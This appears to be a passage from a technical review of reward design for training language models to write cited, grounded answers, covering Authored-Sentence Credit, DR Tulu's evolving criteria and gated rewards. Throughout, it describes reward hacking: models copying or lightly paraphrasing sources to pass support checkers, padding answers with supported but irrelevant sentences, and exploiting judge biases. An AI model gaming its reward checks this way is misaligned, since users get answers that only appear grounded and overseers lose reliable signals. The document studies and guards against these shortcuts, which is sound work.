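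Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the full method had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA, and most of the other versions had only one run.

### Close paraphrases, unanswerable questions and irrelevant facts

The copy test compares strings, so a close paraphrase can earn full credit. A model trained with ASC wrote the sentence about lottery prizes, in which 10 of the 13 words follow the source's order. ASC doesn't remove the checker's bias toward wording close to the source.

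The trained models didn't exploit this much. The percentage of authored sentences with a copy share between 40% and 50%, just under the limit, fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after. Near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. But training was a single pass through 3,689 questions, and a longer run would give a model more chances to learn that light editing is enough. A developer should track near-copies throughout training.

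A more immediate problem is that ASC discourages refusals even when the passages don't contain the answer, because a refusal usually fails either the vacuity test or the support test. The judge found that the passages did not answer the question in 85.4% of the untrained models' 575 refusals. Models trained with ASC answered most of the questions that the untrained models had been right to refuse. The judge generally preferred the refusals to these answers, which won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons.

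According to the judge, the passages contained the answer to only 248 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions, although they may have partly answered some of the others. After training, Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer 0.3% of the 1,000 questions. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate objective for refusing. A developer could label each training question as answerable or unanswerable from its passages and reward only refusals on the unanswerable ones. Some labels would be wrong, since two judge models agreed on 84% of the questions when asked whether the passages contained the answer.

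None of the three tests checks whether a sentence answers the question. "A ferry now takes people across" is authored, supported and not vacuous, so it would earn credit even if the question was why Velden closed its footbridge. In a similar printed sample, a model trained with ASC was asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. It gave the relevant tax rules, then added a 39-word sentence on whether jackpot winners can take their money at once or in yearly payments. Pham and colleagues correctly count that sentence as grounded, but the user hadn't asked about it.

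### Other ways to reward rewording

Pham and colleagues know of no earlier faithfulness reward that credits only sentences written in the model's own words. Other recent rewards discourage copying in other ways, and each shows something a designer should check.

A model can avoid a penalty for exact copies by changing one word. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) trains models to rewrite Catalan sentences in simpler language, with a reward that compares each rewrite with the original and with a reference simplification. The reward includes a copy penalty of 0.5, which applies only when the output is identical to the original and the reference is not. The rest of the reward therefore has to encourage any further changes.

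A different approach is to pay only for improvement over the source. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained small models to rewrite web pages as better training text for other models. Their reward for a rewrite $x'$ of a page $x$ includes the gain in quality

$$r_{\text{quality}} = Q(x') - Q(x)$$

where $Q$ is the score that a language model gives for features such as coherence and focus. The reward also includes fixed bonuses if the rewrite stays close to the original in meaning, keeps its structure and is no more than 25% longer. A verbatim copy collects all three bonuses but gains nothing in quality, so a model has to improve the page to earn more. The trained models kept the content well, preserving 95% of the pages' key points.

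The same subtraction could work for answers, though this is untested. A judge would score how useful the model's answer is, and the reward would be that score minus the score of the best passage pasted in unchanged. A copied answer would then get a reward of about zero. But a model could still get a positive reward by deleting the irrelevant parts of a passage and copying the rest.

*DR Tulu* scores research reports by criteria that change during training. A language model compares several reports on the same question and writes new criteria for what they do well or badly. The paper says a negative criterion can suppress habits such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. The new criteria could also catch shortcuts nobody foresaw. However, the system discards any criterion on which all the reports get the same score, so it would drop the one against copying if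 every report copied equally.

The wording of a judge's instructions can discourage paraphrase. Zhu and colleagues have a language model rate how well a cited snippet supports a statement, and their description of "fully supported" includes that the two are "almost identical". A judge that follows this literally would give a good paraphrase a lower score. Before training, a developer can check whether the judge scores copied and reworded versions of the same fact equally.

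Where the copying happens also matters. The overlap reward in *Copy Less, Ground More* applies to a model's reasoning, because correct answers tended to follow reasoning that copied from the right passages and not from the rest. This doesn't conflict with ASC if the copy test covers only the final answer, since the model can then copy a passage while it reasons and write the answer in its own words.

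### Make room for short, marked quotations

ASC gives a copied sentence no credit even when the exact wording matters. Suppose a patient asks about a discharge letter and the model replies, "The letter sets the dose at 'one 5 mg tablet every morning with food'." Eight of the 14 words come from the letter, so the sentence counts as copied. Its credit of zero becomes the lowest advantage in the group, so training makes such sentences less likely.

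A general preference for paraphrase can damage a model's ability to quote. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 passages that models had memorized, had a larger model paraphrase each one, and used DPO to train models to prefer the paraphrase. Afterwards, Tulu3-8B copied less in creative writing. But when asked for the opening of a well-known book or poem, it produced a close match in only 5.5% of cases, down from 28.0%, even though the training passages were ordinary web text.

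A label in the prompt solved most of this problem. In another version, Chen and colleagues added "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to the prompt, reversed the preference wherever copying was allowed, and mixed in general training data. With "Yes", the model could still quote in 27.5% of cases. With "No", it continued memorized web passages closely in 7.6% of cases, compared with 19.9% before training. The "No" label also lowered the score on one test of following instructions from 32.8 to 23.9.

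For answers based on sources, a developer could exempt quotations from ASC's copy test. This is a design suggestion, and it would need testing:

1. Software checks that the words inside quotation marks occur in the source, that each quote is short (ten words, for instance), and that the total taken from the source stays under a limit.
2. A sentence with an allowed quote gets an advantage of zero, and its credit doesn't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation.
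3. Copied words outside quotation marks still count as copying.
4. The exemption applies only if the answer also contains at least one grounded sentence.

Rewarding quoted sentences for support would bring back over-quoting, because the checker accepts nearly every accurate quotation. With an advantage of zero, quoting is worthwhile only when the model's own sentence would probably fall below the group's average. In the footbridge example, an unsupported sentence has an advantage of −0.77, so the model would do better to quote the source when it is unsure of a fact and write its own sentence when it can state the fact reliably.

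The exemption could still teach a cautious model to quote whenever it is unsure, so the total needs a limit. An advantage of zero may not be enough for contracts or dosage instructions, because training on other sentences could make the model quote less in general, as it did in the experiments with memorized text. The developer could label the training questions where exact wording matters and give positive credit for a correct, marked quotation only on those.

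## Keep the quality of the whole answer in the reward

A support checker receives one sentence and the passages, but not the question, so it can't detect that a supported sentence is irrelevant or that the answer leaves out what the user asked for. Authored-Sentence Credit can't detect these problems either.

Pham and colleagues had two judge models compare whole answers from each trained model with answers from the same model before training. The table averages the results over four models and five question sets. A win rate below 50% means the judge preferred the untrained model overall.

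| Training | Support reward | Wins against the untrained model, by judge | Reference answer's key points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | – | 45.0% |
| Plain reward with a KL penalty | 92.7 | 43.6%, 43.4% | 42.0% |
| Copy penalty too | 90.2 | 34.8%, 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Each sentence rewarded for support alone | 92.2 | 49.5%, 48.0% | 45.1% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 90.6 | 51.0%, 49.1% | 46.8% |

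Every method raised the support reward, but the one that raised it most made the answers worse, according to both judges. Those answers also covered fewer key points than answers from before training. To prevent this, the reward needs a term for the quality of the whole answer.

### Separate rewards for facts and citations

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, now an old model, with three rewards. The first used a list of key facts that came with each training question. An answer gained 0.2 for each key fact it contained and lost 0.2 for each one it missed. The second, citation recall, added 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages supported and subtracted 0.2 for each sentence that they didn't. The third, citation precision, added 0.2 for each citation that helped support its sentence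 and subtracted 0.2 for each one that didn't.

Equal weights don't give these goals equal influence, because the total is a sum. Including one more key fact raises the total by 0.4, because that fact's score changes from −0.2 to +0.2. Adding a supported sentence with a useful citation also raises the total by 0.4, even if the user didn't ask about its content. The list of key facts is finite, but a model can always add another sentence, so a reward like this needs a limit on length. Huang and colleagues allowed at most five sentences on ASQA and ELI5 when they generated training examples.

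They built those examples one sentence at a time. The model wrote two continuations for each of eight partial answers, and a program kept the eight results with the highest total rewards. The model later learned to imitate the best finished answer. To test what each reward contributed, the researchers repeated the procedure with only the reward for facts, and then with only the two rewards for citations. QAMPARI, the third dataset, asks for lists of items.

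| Questions | Rewards used | Key facts found | Citation recall | Citation precision | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | All three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 75.0% | 51.3 |
| | Facts only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 56.3 |
| | Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 75.7% | 55.9 |
| QAMPARI | All three | 17.5% | 20.6% | 21.7% | 11.2 |
| | Facts only | 23.1% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 15.3 |
| | Citations only | 12.6% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 10.9 |
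| ELI5 | All three | 11.9% | 61.3% | 56.5% | 83.0 |
| | Facts only | 13.6% | 41.1% | 43.4% | 88.4 |
| | Citations only | 11.2% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 84.3 |

When rewarded only for facts, the model wrote the longest answers and found the most facts on all three datasets, but citation recall fell by 28 points on ASQA and 20 on ELI5. On QAMPARI, the share of listed items that were correct also fell, from 20.7% to 18.1%.

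Training with a reward for citations alone lowered the score for facts by less than one point on ASQA and ELI5, but by more than a quarter on QAMPARI. A developer who tested only on questions that call for explanations, like those in ASQA and ELI5, might therefore conclude that the reward for facts is unnecessary.

It is hardest for a model to be both correct and well cited when the search results are poor. On ELI5, the retrieved passages contained 9.1% of the key facts, while ChatGPT's answers contained 13.5%. A model can score higher for correctness by adding facts from memory, but it then has no passage to cite for them.

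A reward for including the right facts penalizes a copied answer only if the copied text lacks them. ASQA's short reference answers can appear in a pasted passage as easily as in a good explanation. Huang and colleagues mention that their models' answers became more extractive after training.

### Require a good answer before evidence counts

A developer can reward evidence only when the answer is good enough, instead of adding the scores for quality and evidence. GopherCite's raters followed a similar rule.

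Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, built such a gate for agents that search the web for hard-to-find facts. Let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be a score for evidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,A + \alpha\,A\,E$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations. A correct answer earns 0.7 without any credited evidence and up to 1 with it.

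To calculate $E$, a language model breaks the question into single clues. A clue counts if the response names the people or things the clue refers to, the cited pages support it, and a chain of supported clues connects it to the final answer. $E$ is the share of clues that count, divided by the highest share any answer to that question achieved. The program considers at most 20 cited pages per response, so an agent can't satisfy the clues by citing everything it found.

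On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 16.0% when trained with a reward for correct answers alone and 17.9% when the reward also included the evidence term. When the model could use twice as much text as in training, the scores rose to 18.9% and 24.8%. These results support adding an evidence term to a reward for correct answers, but they don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the comparison doesn't include a reward that simply adds the correctness and evidence scores.

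These questions have one short, known answer. For an open-ended question, a judge model would have to score the answer, and the developer would have to choose a minimum score. If the minimum is so high that every answer in a group fails, they all earn zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the question. A small error by the judge can also move an answer across the minimum and change its reward from zero to more than half the maximum.

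### Criteria that change during training

The evolving criteria of *DR Tulu* are another way to score the whole answer. The Allen Institute for AI and several universities released the 8-billion-parameter model in November 2025 and published a version of the paper with a longer training run at a 2026 conference. The criteria for each question change as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches for material on the question, and a language model uses the results to write initial criteria, which stay in use throughout.
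2. At each training step, the model being trained writes eight answers to the question.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the answers, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones. Positive criteria reward a strength, and negative criteria penalize a fault.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
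5. A program drops any new criterion on which all the answers got the same score, ranks the rest by standard deviation, and keeps at most five.

If $J_k$ is an answer's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults, the answer's total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k > 0} w_k}$$

The ranking favours criteria that divide the answers evenly. If four of the eight answers copy their sources, a criterion against copying has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible. If only one copies, it is 0.33, and five criteria with a wider spread would displace the one against copying. So the penalty could disappear while the model still copies occasionally, although GPT-4.1 could write the criterion again at a later step.

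The institute's announcement of *DR Tulu* lists copying, padding and excessive citation as habits that negative criteria penalize. But neither the paper nor its appendices contain a criterion against copying or a measurement of how much the model copied. The only negative criterion whose effect they show concerns computer code. In a small trial that repeatedly asked for the same survey article, some answers contained irrelevant Python code. The code was rarer after training with new criteria that penalized it than after training with one fixed criterion.

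GPT-4.1-mini would also have difficulty applying a criterion against copying, because its instructions contain the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the retrieved text. Unless the criterion quoted the copied words, the model would have to judge from the style whether a passage came from a source. Calculating the copy share with a program would be more reliable.

The missing measurement matters because copying could have produced part of the gains in citation precision and recall. On a set of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. Copying is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the reports also scored higher for depth and for covering the required content.

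Removing the changing criteria lowered performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over 2,500 training steps. The changing criteria gave a modest gain over the initial criteria, which already drew on search results.

*DR Tulu* also used a separate citation reward. Citation quality made up 60% of it, and the other 40% depended on whether the cited passages existed. Claims that the judge classed as needing no citation got full marks for quality, which leaves some room for vacuous sentences. The researchers turned the citation reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving results and was slowing training. To test that decision, they trained versions with and without the reward from step 650 to step 1,300. The version without it averaged 61.2 points across four benchmarks, and the version with it averaged 60.6.

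In the final run, however, citation performance later dropped, and the researchers turned the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. A model can evidently keep citing well for a while without the reward, but the 650-step comparison was too short to show whether this lasts.

### The same answers under different rewards

An invented case shows how these designs differ. The question is again why Velden closed its footbridge, and the model writes three answers:

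- **Copied non-answer:** "The Velden footbridge opened in 1931 and carried about 900 people a day."
- **Copied answer:** the source's sentence about the inspectors and the rusted rods.
- **Original answer:** "Nearly half of the rods carrying the deck had rusted. The council closed the bridge after an inspection."

Suppose the checker accepts the copied sentences but wrongly rejects the first sentence of the original answer because it fails to do the arithmetic. The original answer then has a support score $s$ of 0.5, and each copied one scores 1. A judge gives the non-answer a quality score $q$ of 0.2 and the other two 0.8. The fixed mixture is

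$$R = w\,q + (1-w)\,s$$

with $w = 0.4$. The gate pays the same mixture, but only if quality is at least 0.5. The new criterion subtracts 0.5 from the quality score of a copied answer. In the last column, only sentences in the model's own words can count as supported.

| Answer | Fixed mixture | With a gate | With a criterion against copying | With support for authored sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
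| Copied non-answer | 0.68 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Copied answer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Original answer | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The copied non-answer beats the original answer under the fixed mixture and loses under the other three designs. Raising the weight on quality would also fix this case. If the non-answer leads by $\Delta s$ in support and trails by $\Delta q$ in quality, the original answer wins when

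$$w > \frac{\Delta s}{\Delta s + \Delta q}$$

Here the threshold is $0.5/1.1$, or about 0.45. But the right weight depends on how often the checker rejects good sentences, which varies between types of question. A gate works without an exact weight if the judge can reliably recognise a non-answer.

The copied answer is as good as the original one and better supported, so neither a gate on quality nor a higher weight on it makes the original score higher. The criterion against copying would have to subtract more than 0.75 to reverse the order. Crediting only authored sentences reverses it directly, so it makes sense to combine that credit with a score for the whole answer. Evolving criteria are most useful for faults that neither the credit nor the score covers, such as the Python code.

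Nobody has published a comparison of these combinations in training, so a developer should try each one on the untrained model's samples first.

### The judge's biases and cost

Models can also learn shortcuts when a judge scores the whole answer. According to the announcement of *DR Tulu*, models trained with a general-purpose judge learn to sound comprehensive without combining sources, to cite evidence that is easy to find instead of the most relevant evidence, and to exploit the judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths. In the paper's experiments, a model trained with one general set of criteria for every question performed worse than it had before reinforcement learning.

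More specific criteria leave less to the judge's taste, so "mentions the rusted rods" is easier to apply consistently than "discusses the causes thoroughly". When a language model wrote criteria for *DR Tulu* without searching, 22% of them stated a specific fact that the answer should contain, compared with 56% when it had search results.

A high score from the training judge still doesn't guarantee a good model. A version of *DR Tulu* that skipped the initial supervised training earned the highest reward during reinforcement learning but did much worse on the final tests. The researchers suggest that it may have learned preferences of GPT-4.1-mini that the other judges in those tests didn't share.

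To guard against such biases in their evaluation, Pham and colleagues showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders. They also used trial answers to settle the judges' instructions before comparing any trained models, so that the instructions would favour neither copied text nor padding. Human annotators who didn't know which method produced each answer broadly agreed with the judges about the KL penalty, preferring the answer from Authored-Sentence Credit 28 times and the one from the KL run 14 times.

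To check whether a training judge rewards padding, a developer can also add a supported but irrelevant sentence to a good answer. This addition shouldn't raise the answer's score.

Scoring whole answers can take considerable time and computing power. The final *DR Tulu* run took 70 days on 16 processors, about 27,000 processor-hours, and limits on calls to outside services slowed it more than limits on computing power did. Each step used 32 questions with eight answers each. Scoring those 256 answers on five changing criteria takes 1,280 calls to the judge per step, or about five million over 4,000 steps, not counting the initial criteria.

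Checking citations can take more calls. The finished model's reports on scientific questions averaged about 36 citations. If each training answer had that many cited claims, using one call to check each claim would add about 9,000 calls per step.

A smaller judge makes this cheaper and keeps most of the benefit. The model averaged 53.9 points before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, it averaged 59.6 with the GPT judges and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, wrote and applied the criteria. A developer can save more money by running the citation judge on a random sample of answers and returning to judging every answer if the scores fall.
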